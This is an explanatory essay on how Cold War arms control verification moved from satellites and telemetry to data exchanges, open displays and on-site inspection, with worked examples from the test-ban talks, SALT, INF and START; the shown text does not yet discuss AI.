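# How arms control verification grew more intrusive, from satellites to on-site inspection, and what that suggests for AI

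## What verification is and what makes it intrusive

Arms control verification is how one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement to limit its weapons. It became a central problem of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted limits on each other's nuclear forces but had little reason to trust each other. From 1972 they checked such limits mostly by satellite. By 1997 states had agreed to let foreign inspectors into missile plants, chemical factories and even nuclear sites that the host had never declared. Much of that access disappeared after 2000, and New START, the last treaty under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026.

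### Monitoring, verification and compliance

Monitoring is collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether that state is keeping an agreement. Compliance is keeping the agreement, though some writers use the word more broadly. *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses it to cover everything from the first data to the response to a violation.

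SIPRI gives an example from SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which barred either side from increasing an existing missile's throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can lift) by more than 5 per cent. When sensors picked up a Soviet test flight, analysts would turn the signals into an estimate with a margin of error. SIPRI thought it quite possible that the methods of the day could establish a 5 per cent change with only about 50 per cent confidence. Somebody then had to decide whether such uncertain evidence amounted to a breach. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes that decision as essentially political. More sensitive monitors don't remove the difficulty, because they also raise more false alarms, and a government that accuses its treaty partner over an earthquake or a routine exercise faces consequences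 for the mistake.

The United States and Russia would run their satellites, radars and listening stations (called national technical means, or NTM, in treaties) with or without a treaty, as Woolf points out, because these supply basic intelligence. On-site inspections happen only where a treaty provides for them. Information from either source can verify compliance only if the two sides have agreed on what the treaty limits. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 but contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number, so the United States could not verify the limit, even though its inspectors were still visiting Russian bases under an older treaty, START.

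A verdict on compliance is also worth little if nothing follows from it. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties with Moscow because the United States might catch every violation and then lack the weapons or the will to respond. If a response is credible, monitoring can also deter violations. A state that expects its violations to be discovered has to hide them, which means constructing or altering buildings and spending more money, and its own planners may come to doubt the military value of what they have hidden. Woolf adds a benefit that is harder to measure, the confidence that two governments gain from years of resolving questions together.

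### Adequate and effective verification

No treaty is "100% verifiable", in Woolf's phrase, so governments have to decide how much risk they will accept. During the SALT talks of the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. A militarily significant violation is one that could undermine the other side's security.

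Suppose a treaty caps each side at 500 missiles, and 100 hidden extras would be enough to upset the military balance. A cheater that can build five a month needs 20 months to build them. If the other side needs 12 months to prepare a counter, its monitors have to detect the cheating within the first 8 months to be in time. The cheater would have 40 illegal missiles by then, which is tolerable under the adequate standard. If it could build ten a month, it would have all 100 in 10 months, and the treaty would fail the standard even if the monitors spotted the first missile on the day it left the factory.

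Reagan administration officials thought this too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union had shown it was willing to break provisions even without military gain, and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to tolerate this. Their standard, "effective" verification, required monitoring to catch lesser breaches too, wherever Washington might need to respond politically, so in the example the first illegal missile matters as well as the fortieth.

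The two standards grew closer once these officials had their own treaty to defend. Paul Nitze, a negotiator and adviser under Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of US and Soviet missiles, gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that Moscow could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unnoticed. That is close to the 1970s test, and Woolf's summary of what Washington has meant by "effectively verifiable" also refers to militarily significant violations and time to respond. The different wording seems to have reflected different attitudes to the Soviet Union more than differences in what the monitors could deliver.

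A government can also choose a verification standard to prevent a treaty. According to *The Theory and the Technology of Verification*, an academic study, quarrelling over inspection rules is easier than opposing negotiations in public. Its main case is the talks on reducing troops in Central Europe, where the Soviet Union had the larger armies. The Soviets insisted that the limits be checked only by satellites and other NTM, and thirteen years of talks produced nothing. The study also faults Reagan's early demand for "iron-clad" verification. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government asks for too much out of fear or because it wants no agreement, and both motives played a part in the test ban talks of the early 1960s.

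### Six questions about intrusiveness

Diplomats usually reserve the word "intrusive" for on-site inspection and call satellites non-intrusive. SIPRI found this odd, and gave the example of a householder. Strangers photograph his property from the air, monitor his telephone and post, question his visitors afterwards and track his finances. By the diplomats' usage, none of this is intrusive as long as the strangers stay off his property.

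A more useful definition of intrusiveness is how far a verification measure reaches into places, records and activities that a state would otherwise keep closed. Six questions help assess this for any set of rules, and the table applies them to a missile depot under the imaginary 500-missile treaty.

| Question | An answer that intrudes little | An answer that intrudes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| What do inspectors observe? | The number of missile canisters | The missiles inside, and the depot's records |
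| Has the host declared the place? | Yes, it is on an agreed list | No, it could be any building in the country |
| Who starts the visit? | A fixed calendar | The other side, whenever it has a suspicion |
| How much notice does the host get? | Several weeks | A few hours |
| Can the host refuse? | Yes, without giving reasons | No |
| Which instruments may inspectors use? | Their eyes and a tape measure | Cameras, radiation detectors, samples to take home |

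The six answers affect one another. If the host can truck its surplus missiles away in twelve hours, a visit with a day's notice will never find them, but the inspectors will still learn the layout of the depot. The host then gives up secrets while the other side gains almost no assurance. Counting canisters on a surprise visit might provide much more assurance and reveal less. The number of visits also matters because it multiplies whatever the six answers allow.

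An inspector who comes to count missiles also sees the thickness of the doors, the guard posts and the road the trucks use, all of which would interest an attacker. Access good enough to prove compliance may therefore expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. This is the transparency-security trade-off, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who developed a formal theory of it. Even a government with no illegal missiles may have good reason to refuse inspectors entry.

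### Inspection as espionage, 1946 to 1963

Before 1945, verification in practice meant victors checking the defeated. The Allies ran a control commission in Germany after the First World War, and Germany and Italy ran theirs in France after 1940. According to *The Theory and the Technology of Verification*, both efforts failed because local authorities hid equipment and trained men in secret. During the Cold War, by contrast, neither side could impose inspection on the other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all nuclear material under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

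At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory to check it. Over the buffet afterwards Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, turned him down. An American note-taker described the reaction as "100 percent negative" in the *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Khrushchev objected that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only let each side's intelligence services confirm what they already knew in fragments. A week later Eisenhower told his advisers that Khrushchev had also called the idea impractical and mostly propaganda, and had pressed a Soviet inspection plan of 10 May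 instead. Eisenhower had offered to accept that plan if Moscow accepted his, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

The Soviets had some reason to be suspicious of the American proposal. It was meant partly to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and partly to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet military, according to *Open Skies*, a study of the 1955 offer and its later revival. Even so, a chronology in the document archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, records that in November 1955 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov was willing to consider aerial photography "at the concluding stage" of disarmament. Leaving inspection until the end made some sense, because by then it would confirm that a country had disarmed without showing its rival where to find weapons it still had.

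The dispute became concrete in talks on banning nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and ten ships, backed by on-site inspection, could detect and identify explosions down to a few kilotons. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes how the political negotiators then disagreed about nearly everything the scientists had left open. The United States and Britain wanted an international body that could decide by majority vote, while the Soviet Union wanted a system it could control within its own borders. The United States wanted foreigners to staff the posts, but the Soviet Union wanted its own people to fill almost all the jobs at posts on its territory. American scientists also worried that a cheater could test inside a huge underground cavity and reduce the seismic signal by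 a factor of 100 or more.

Much of the dispute was about underground tests, because seismographs could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. Early in 1959 the Americans presented new data that seemed to show far more earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than the Geneva scientists had assumed. The figure was too high by a significant factor, but secrecy around the work delayed the correction for years, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. Soviet negotiators saw the new data as a diversion. Khrushchev still made a concession in May 1959, suggesting that the powers agree on a fixed yearly number of inspections so that nobody would need to vote on, or veto, each one. He argued that the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". American officials reasoned similarly.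 In March 1959 Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, reported that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence".

The number of annual inspections was still unsettled. A summit in Paris in May 1960 was meant to settle it, but it collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory on 1 May. In 1961 the Kennedy administration asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. That November Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

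Khrushchev renewed the offer after the Cuban missile crisis. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections, apparently believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already proposed two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten; the two sides had talked informally and without an interpreter. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), offering safeguards against spying on the way to a site and conceding that a suspicious tremor might occur next to a sensitive defence installation. He refused to limit inspections to earthquake zones, as Khrushchev wished, because a tremor where earthquakes are rare was the most suspicious. By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections.

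On a simple calculation, three inspections a year would have had less than half the chance of catching a secret test that seven would. Burr and Montford trace the earlier American figure of 20 to a rule of visiting one in five of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If five of the 100 were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached one, the chance of catching at least one would be 68 per cent with 20 visits, 31 per cent with seven and 14 per cent with three. The real odds would have been better, because intelligence would have guided the choice of sites. Still, both seven and three fell far short of the certainty that conservative senators demanded, and seismologists could not calculate whether a 14 per cent chance would deter Khrushchev. Daley writes that technical experts supplied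 neither number, which seems right, although the original 20 did come from a rule.

Some participants thought five inspections was the natural compromise. According to the National Academies' account, neither leader felt secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit getting three. Even agreement on five might not have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about automatic seismic stations, where Moscow offered three and Washington wanted eight to ten, and they had not settled how an inspection would proceed.

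On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections, again citing espionage, and said that he would sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a concern unrelated to hidden tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days. The Western powers had long held that a treaty without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST's oral history of the talks, *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). They could accept this treaty, which contained no inspections, because each side could monitor the three environments with its own instruments. Underground tests stayed legal and, as Burr and Montford observe, became routine.

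## Satellites and telemetry under SALT, 1969 to 1979

After the 1963 test ban, each side monitored the other with its own instruments. The United States did part of this from orbit with its Vela satellites, which could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes them as in effect the first satellites to verify a treaty. That history draws on declassified papers of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that ran American spy satellites. In November 1969 the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki. The talks covered missiles, which are harder to monitor than explosions, but again neither side would send inspectors.

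### What the instruments could see

American photography of the Soviet Union had improved quickly during the 1960s. CORONA satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, covered huge areas in enough detail to show buildings, submarines and aircraft. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took much sharper pictures of a few places that CORONA had found, which let analysts estimate such things as a missile's range. Both types dropped their film to Earth in capsules, and in the early years interpreters waited days to see it.

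Delays of that length mattered little for the largest weapons. Most intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood in silos, and digging a silo takes long enough for a satellite to photograph the work in progress. In 1968 American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year, because CORONA would have photographed them. Missile submarines in port and the large radars of a missile defence system were also hard to hide. Other satellites, along with ground stations, ships and aircraft, recorded radar transmissions and the telemetry from missile tests.

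Satellite photographs could not show a missile in a warehouse, the number of warheads under a nose cone or the output of a factory. Mobile launchers were also hard to find. In 1969 the NRO estimated that a search for mobile missile-defence launchers might require photographing every built-up area twice in six months.

NRO officers thought the negotiators expected too much of the agency's satellites. In January 1971 one wrote of the need to "temper the optimism" about them. In August 1972 Lew Allen, the general in charge of the NRO's satellite projects, worried that a missile-defence interceptor could be disguised as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile. Its tests might transmit no telemetry, and photographs would probably not reveal the disguise.

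### Limits on launchers

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union rejected it, ostensibly because checking it would have required extensive on-site inspection. Around 1966 American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could monitor more easily. Sidney Graybeal, a former American official for treaty compliance, gave this account in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a secret hearing later made public. He suspected that the Soviets also rejected the freeze because they were behind and did not want to lock in the gap.

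The Interim Agreement, signed in May 1972, accordingly limited launchers. Neither side could start building fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launch tubes on submarines, but for each one above 740 it had to dismantle an older launcher. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed at the same time, allowed each side two missile-defence sites, one around its capital and one around an ICBM field, and a third would have been easy to spot.

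Neither agreement limited how many missiles a country could build or store. SALT II, the follow-on treaty of June 1979, partly closed this gap. Its text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, bans systems for rapidly reloading ICBM launchers and allows only one missile per launcher at the launch sites. A country could still store spare missiles elsewhere, but it could not easily launch one from a silo it had just used. SALT II also barred the Soviet Union from producing the SS-16 missile or its third stage, although satellites could not show what happened inside the factory.

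Even launchers could be miscounted at first. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviets to report six submarine tubes above 740, but they reported 23 above it, which revealed that the American estimate was 17 too low. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that his analysts had noticed one submarine that might already have begun sea trials, and that they later confirmed the Soviet figure. The Soviets were still within the limits because they had started dismantling 34 older launchers.

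### The 1972 rules on watching

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three rules on monitoring. Each side would use its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", would not interfere with the other's NTM, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". In the text that the National Academies reprint, the rule on concealment did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

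SIPRI explains that the reference to international law separates protected monitoring from espionage. A state that had promised not to hide its silos from satellites could still pursue spies and camouflage anything the treaty did not cover. The boundary is blurred in practice because satellite photographs of silos also show whatever is next to them.

American officials worried about what the phrase left open. They had planned to state for the record that neither side had to change how it currently operated its NTM, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent. On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed course and warned that they would respond to any such statement by saying the article was adequate as it stood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department and the CIA preferred to say nothing. According to The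 Space Review, an NRO officer speculated that without an agreed statement the Soviets might someday challenge American satellites, or listening stations in third countries.

Questions about compliance went to a new body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. In 1973 American satellites found the Soviets digging silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. New ICBM silos would have broken the Interim Agreement, but the photographs didn't show what these silos were for. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and the United States accepted this only in early 1977, after more discussion and intelligence.

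The ban on concealment affected the Americans too. Crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with shelters against the weather, and from 1973 they used up to twelve prefabricated ones at a time, each about 2,700 square feet. The Soviets complained that their satellites could not see underneath. The United States insisted that the shelters were legal but cut their size by almost half in 1977, and stopped using them in May 1979 after the Soviets continued to object. In early 1977, the Soviets stretched a large net over a test silo they were converting. American officials pointed out that it could hide an illegal increase in the silo's size. The Soviets denied that the rule applied but later took the net down. SALT II then banned any silo shelter that impeded verification.

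Graybeal told a Senate committee that the shelters were the only legitimate complaint the Soviets had raised. His concession counts in favour of the commission, where each side could press the other without the public assuming that every question meant a violation.

### How SALT II counted warheads that nobody could see

By the late 1970s the most important change in both arsenals was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Americans had studied a ban on MIRV testing in 1969, but their own spy satellites also released several objects in space. These were film capsules, and the coming HEXAGON satellite would carry four. Allen reported that neither weight, drag, nor time of release would distinguish the capsules from warheads reliably enough to write a verifiable ban. This was one obstacle among others,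 and the 1972 agreements did not restrict MIRVs.

SALT II limited MIRVed missiles, which carry several independently targetable warheads, by classifying launchers and missiles by type. If either side had developed and tested a type of launcher for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, except those used only for testing and training. A missile type counted as MIRVed once it had flown with two or more such warheads, even if it had also flown with a single warhead.

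According to the figures the two sides declared on signing, the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine tubes and 156 heavy bombers, 2,504 in all. It would have had to scrap 104 to meet the first ceiling of 2,400, then 150 more to reach 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within those totals, each side could have only 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, and the Soviets had 608.

Suppose the Soviets convert 100 older silos to the type that launches the SS-19, a missile they had tested both with one warhead and with six, and put the one-warhead version in 60 of them. The silos all look the same from orbit. SALT II counts all 100 as launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, which raises the Soviet total from 608 to 708 and leaves room for 112 more under the limit of 820. A treaty that counted only the silos actually holding multiple-warhead missiles would put the total at 648 and leave room for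 172, but the United States would have to take Moscow's word about the other 60. The SALT II rule leaves the Soviets with 60 fewer places, but it can be verified without opening any silos.

The rule works only if the other side can see which kind of launcher fires which missile, so SALT II banned concealing this during tests. It also required any new or substantially altered launcher to have external features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles. At two existing missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the sides agreed to count every ICBM launcher as MIRVed, apparently because no one could tell the silos apart by eye.

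The treaty also used flight tests to set the limit on warheads per missile. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three. With seven each, its 550 Minuteman IIIs would have carried 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. The United States promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three, but the Soviets could check only the promise about testing. The treaty also limited the release manoeuvres a missile could make in a test, even if it released nothing, so that neither side could practise delivering extra warheads.

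Aircraft needed a different rule because the same airframe could do several jobs. An aeroplane of a heavy bomber type was left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not perform a bomber's mission. The Soviets used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. To tell which aircraft of existing bomber types carried long-range cruise missiles, any difference visible from outside was enough, even one without a function.

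### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

Some SALT II limits depended on a missile's performance, which could not be determined from photographs. The clearest example is the 5 per cent limit on changes in throw-weight. Suppose a missile's last stage has a thrust of 200,000 newtons, and telemetry shows it accelerating at 40 metres per second squared just before it burns out. Dividing thrust by acceleration gives a mass of 5,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is 4,000 kilograms. A 5 per cent increase in throw-weight would add 200 kilograms and reduce the acceleration to about 38.5 metres per second squared. Analysts would therefore have to detect a difference in acceleration of under 4 per cent while relying on estimates of thrust and empty weight.

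Encrypting the acceleration channel removes the most direct evidence. American officials had seen this danger in 1969, when they discussed how to define a ban on suppressing telemetry. The Soviets later encrypted data from some of their missile tests, possibly breaching the 1972 rule on concealment. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry but prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" where this impeded verification.

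The difficulty was deciding which information that was. If the Soviets encrypted a channel and called it irrelevant, the Americans would have to explain why they needed it, and so reveal what they could intercept and how well they understood it. Graybeal expected talks about telemetry to be among the most sensitive and dangerous under SALT II. He still defended the vague wording. A precise list of protected channels would have exposed American methods at once and encouraged the Soviets to hide whatever was not on the list.

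His argument is sound but incomplete, because vague wording also gave Moscow leeway. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encryption among the violations he cited. The Senate had never ratified the treaty, so the sentence on telemetry never became a binding obligation. Later agreements avoided the problem by having the two sides share telemetry.

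### Why this step cost so little

Khrushchev had treated inspection as spying, but a decade later his successors signed a treaty that protected spy satellites, by which time they had their own. In January 1971 an American officer's summary of the round of talks that had ended the month before noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". Both sides therefore wanted the rule against interfering with satellites, and neither had to admit foreign inspectors to get it.

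Verifying SALT by satellite also cost little. In 1969 the NRO planned eight photographic launches a year and thought that SALT might at worst require twelve, at an extra cost of $144 million. Instead, launches fell to five a year by 1974. President Richard Nixon's administration cancelled the HEXAGON satellite in spring 1969 to save money, but reversed the decision after CIA papers showed that the American SALT proposals depended on its pictures.

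Nobody had to admit that the satellites existed, either. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed an open satellite system just for checking treaties, so that the secret satellites could stay secret. The administration turned him down and relied on the phrase "national technical means" instead. American officials feared that displaying satellite pictures of other countries might start a movement to ban such satellites or provoke Soviet interference with them. President Jimmy Carter did not publicly acknowledge the satellites until October 1978, when he would soon need the Senate's support for SALT II.

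This secrecy made the evidence harder to use. A Soviet missile-defence radar near Moscow once illuminated an American signals satellite, and the State Department wanted to protest this as interference. The NRO objected because a protest would reveal that the satellite had recorded the radar. Graybeal, however, testified that he knew of no compliance question that the United States had held back to protect its sources. He also thought that Soviet uncertainty about what the Americans could see was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

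## Data exchanges, open displays and shared telemetry

A state can make another's satellites more useful without admitting inspectors, for instance by handing over a list of its missiles or rolling them out of their shelters when asked. Diplomats call such steps cooperative measures. The SALT agreements contained a few, including the ban on concealment. The INF Treaty of 1987 added many more, as did START, the 1991 treaty that limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces.

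### Lists of weapons and sites

American negotiators insisted that SALT II include an "agreed data base". Both sides thought it historic when the Soviet Union agreed to supply its own figures, according to Allan Krass in *Technology and politics*, a chapter in SIPRI's 1985 study. But the data base gave only the number of weapons in each category, so an analyst who found a launcher could not prove the Soviet figure wrong without counting the whole Soviet force.

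The INF Treaty's lists also gave locations. In the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), each side lists every missile and launcher of the banned class it had on 1 November 1987, and the sites and deployment areas where it kept them. Each side had to update its list within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and every six months after that. Until it destroyed its missiles, each side could keep them only at the listed locations or in transit between them. Neither side could add new locations, except sites for destroying missiles.

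Krass had given two reasons why a government would hesitate to falsify such a list. It needs accurate figures for its own planning, so it would have to keep two sets of accounts, and a larger fraud would involve more people who might expose it. The other side's intelligence services would also keep collecting their own information, and any discrepancy could reveal the fraud. The INF rules on permitted locations made this second check much stronger, because a single photograph could now be enough to expose the fraud.

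Suppose that Moscow lists 400 launchers for the SS-20, a mobile missile that the treaty banned, but keeps 410, with the extra ten in a forest that appears on no list. American analysts who had only their own estimate of 380 to 430 launchers would find the false figure plausible. On 10 May a satellite photographs one launcher on a forest track, 60 kilometres from the nearest listed place. Before the treaty, this would have been one more picture of a weapon that the Soviets were known to have hundreds of.

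The treaty allowed the launcher to be there only if it was in transit. A transit could last at most 25 days, and the Soviets had to report it no later than 48 hours after it ended. Even if the journey began on the day of the photograph, it had to end by 4 June and be reported by 6 June. If no report arrived by then, the Americans would know, without counting the other 400 launchers, that the Soviets had broken the treaty.

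Moscow could send a false report instead. It would have to give the places and times of departure and arrival, the mode of transport, and the launcher's position at least once every four days in transit. The Americans could then check older photographs of the place the launcher had supposedly left. If they show nine launchers there both before and after the journey, the report is probably false. The next six-monthly update would also have to match the invented journey.

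Satellites would miss the ten launchers if they never left a covered building, but their crews then could not practise moving them. Krass also worried about what happens after a discrepancy. A state that raises it has to reveal some of what it knows, but if the state keeps quiet, it may mistake a clerical error for a deliberate lie for years. The two sides must also agree on what they are counting. NATO and the Warsaw Pact exchanged troop figures in the talks on Central Europe, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on which forces counted as deployed.

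START extended the lists to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. When an entry changed, the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required the owner to report the number, type and location of the weapons and the date of the change. Each mobile ICBM also had a serial number, called a unique identifier. The reports went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent communication offices in the two countries, and the receiving centre had to acknowledge each report within an hour.

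The treaty also restricted where mobile missiles could be based, in ways that made satellite monitoring easier. According to the text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, road-mobile ICBMs had to be based in a "restricted area" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers. The garages there could not be large enough to hold more launchers than the owner had declared. An analyst who counted the garages therefore knew the maximum number of launchers the area could shelter, even with the doors shut.

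A list of missile bases is also a list of targets, and START dealt with this partly through the timing of notifications. Under the rules Woolf describes, a country moving a launcher to another base had to give at least 24 hours' notice of its departure and report its arrival within 48 hours. When launchers scattered for an exercise, the first report was not due until 18 hours after the exercise began. By then they could be anywhere in a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England, so the other side could keep its count up to date without learning their exact locations. The two governments also agreed to keep the coordinates and site diagrams out of the public versions of the lists.

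### Opening the roofs

Lists and photographs could not verify whether a missile was under a roof. This mattered most for the INF Treaty because the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s but could keep the SS-25, a mobile ICBM. The Americans feared it might hide some SS-20s at SS-25 bases.

The treaty therefore let either side ask the other to display the missiles at a base for road-mobile intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters at that base, drive out the launchers with their missiles and leave them uncovered. Everything had to stay in place until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year, and only one base had to comply at a time. In practice the obligation fell on the Soviet Union, because the United States never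 deployed a mobile ICBM.

If the host used all six hours to prepare, the other side still had six hours to take pictures, and it could time the request so that a satellite would pass overhead. Six hours is also long enough for the host to drive a few illegal launchers away. The display would not reveal them, but a satellite might photograph them on the road, outside any listed place. The main drawback for the host was that one base's missiles sat in the open at a known position for several hours. The rest of the force stayed hidden because the displays were limited to one base at a time.

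The right to displays did not cover SS-25 bases on the sites of SS-20 bases that the Soviets had formally closed. The treaty allowed inspectors to visit those sites instead, so in effect satellites checked some SS-25 bases and inspectors checked the others.

The right to request these displays was to end when a treaty on long-range forces took effect, or three years after the INF Treaty did, whichever came first. The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, so the right ended by 1 June 1991. START, the treaty on long-range forces, did not take effect until December 1994, which left a gap of three and a half years. START used displays more widely. It required both sides to leave weapons covered by the treaty, and the remains of those they had eliminated, in the open for a time so that satellites could record them.

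### Sharing telemetry

SALT II banned encryption of telemetry only where it impeded verification, and the two sides never settled which data that covered. The rule also covered on-board recording and directional transmitters, but on the same condition, as Krass noted in 1985. START avoided the question of which data were covered by dropping the condition and making nearly everything open. During each flight test of a long-range ballistic missile, the testing side had to broadcast all the measurements it made on board. It could not encrypt the signal, jam reception, send the data in a narrow beam that only its own stations could catch, or store the data in a capsule for recovery after the flight.

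The testing side still chose what to measure, but its own engineers needed the measurements, so omitting anything important would have damaged the test. After each flight it had to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, along with the information needed to interpret them, such as which channel carried the acceleration and in what units.

Telemetry can show a missile's launch weight, its throw-weight, how long its engines burned and how many warheads it is built to release. A missile with several warheads usually has a small final stage that turns before releasing each one. If this stage has a constant thrust of 2,000 newtons and burns a negligible mass of fuel, an initial acceleration of 1.00 metre per second squared means that its mass is 2,000 kilograms. A jump to 1.11 means that the mass has fallen to 1,800 kilograms, so an object of 200 kilograms has gone. Two more jumps,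 to 1.25 and then 1.43, show that two more objects of the same mass have gone. If the stage then turns again and its acceleration doesn't change, it may have rehearsed the release of a fourth warhead that it was not carrying.

Shared telemetry helped to verify START because the treaty assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and prohibited testing it with more. Woolf adds that, beyond verifying the treaty's limits, it helped each side understand the other's missiles better and gave each less reason to assume the worst about them.

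As an exception, each side could encrypt or encapsulate the data from up to eleven flight tests a year, and a flight on which it did both counted as two. No more than four of the eleven could be tests of any one missile type that had ever flown with a stage for releasing warheads. A state developing a new missile with several warheads could therefore hide some of its flights but would probably have to leave others open.

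New START, which took effect in February 2011, required much less telemetry sharing than START I. Russia objected that it was testing new missiles while the United States only occasionally flew old ones, so the same rule would make Russia disclose more. The two sides agreed to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, at most five a year, and dropped the general ban on encryption. US Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the new treaty. His claim is plausible because New START did not limit throw-weight or use flight tests to decide how many warheads a missile counted as carrying. US intelligence agencies had still found the data useful, and the State Department wanted some exchange to build confidence.

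### Krass's case against relying on inspectors

In 1985 Krass thought that such measures added significantly to verification and that many people in the West overrated on-site inspection. Data exchanges were also much easier for governments to accept. He expected treaties to rely on the two sides' own satellites and sensors, supported by lists, rules against concealment and a private forum for complaints.

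He mainly criticized challenge inspections. He argued that no government would agree to a visit that was certain to expose it, so the real evidence of a violation would be a refusal. But an innocent government might also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets or because it thought the request was harassment. If everyone treated a refusal as a violation, a state that wanted to leave a treaty could make an unreasonable request and blame the other side for the collapse.

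Krass also doubted that inspectors would find much. His main example was a small underground nuclear test, where even sceptics thought inspection useful. Seismographs could at best narrow the location to an area of about 100 square kilometres. A five-kiloton explosion, buried at least 200 metres deep, might fracture the rock across a zone 700 metres wide, or about 0.4 square kilometres. One drill hole would have about one chance in 250 of hitting that zone. Krass calculated that inspectors would need 225 holes to be 90 per cent certain that no test had taken place, which means drilling more than one a day for up to six months. He warned against taking the figures too seriously, since aftershocks might guide the drilling. Still, they cast doubt on the old quarrel over three or seven inspections a year. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the 1963 test ban for the United States, testified ten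 years later that once he saw what his own experts wanted to do on each visit, he was sure Moscow would never have agreed.

Krass's political forecast soon proved wrong. He had put the chances of agreement on any non-routine inspections in the foreseeable future at "virtually nil". In August 1987 American inspectors entered the Soviet Union to observe an exercise with 16,500 troops and 425 tanks, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress. In December the INF Treaty provided for five more types of inspection, and START later included visits to sites where one side suspected the other of secretly assembling mobile missiles. After decades of Soviet refusals, American agencies had shared Krass's pessimism and paid for so little outside research on inspection equipment that laboratories had to develop much of it during the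 negotiations or afterwards.

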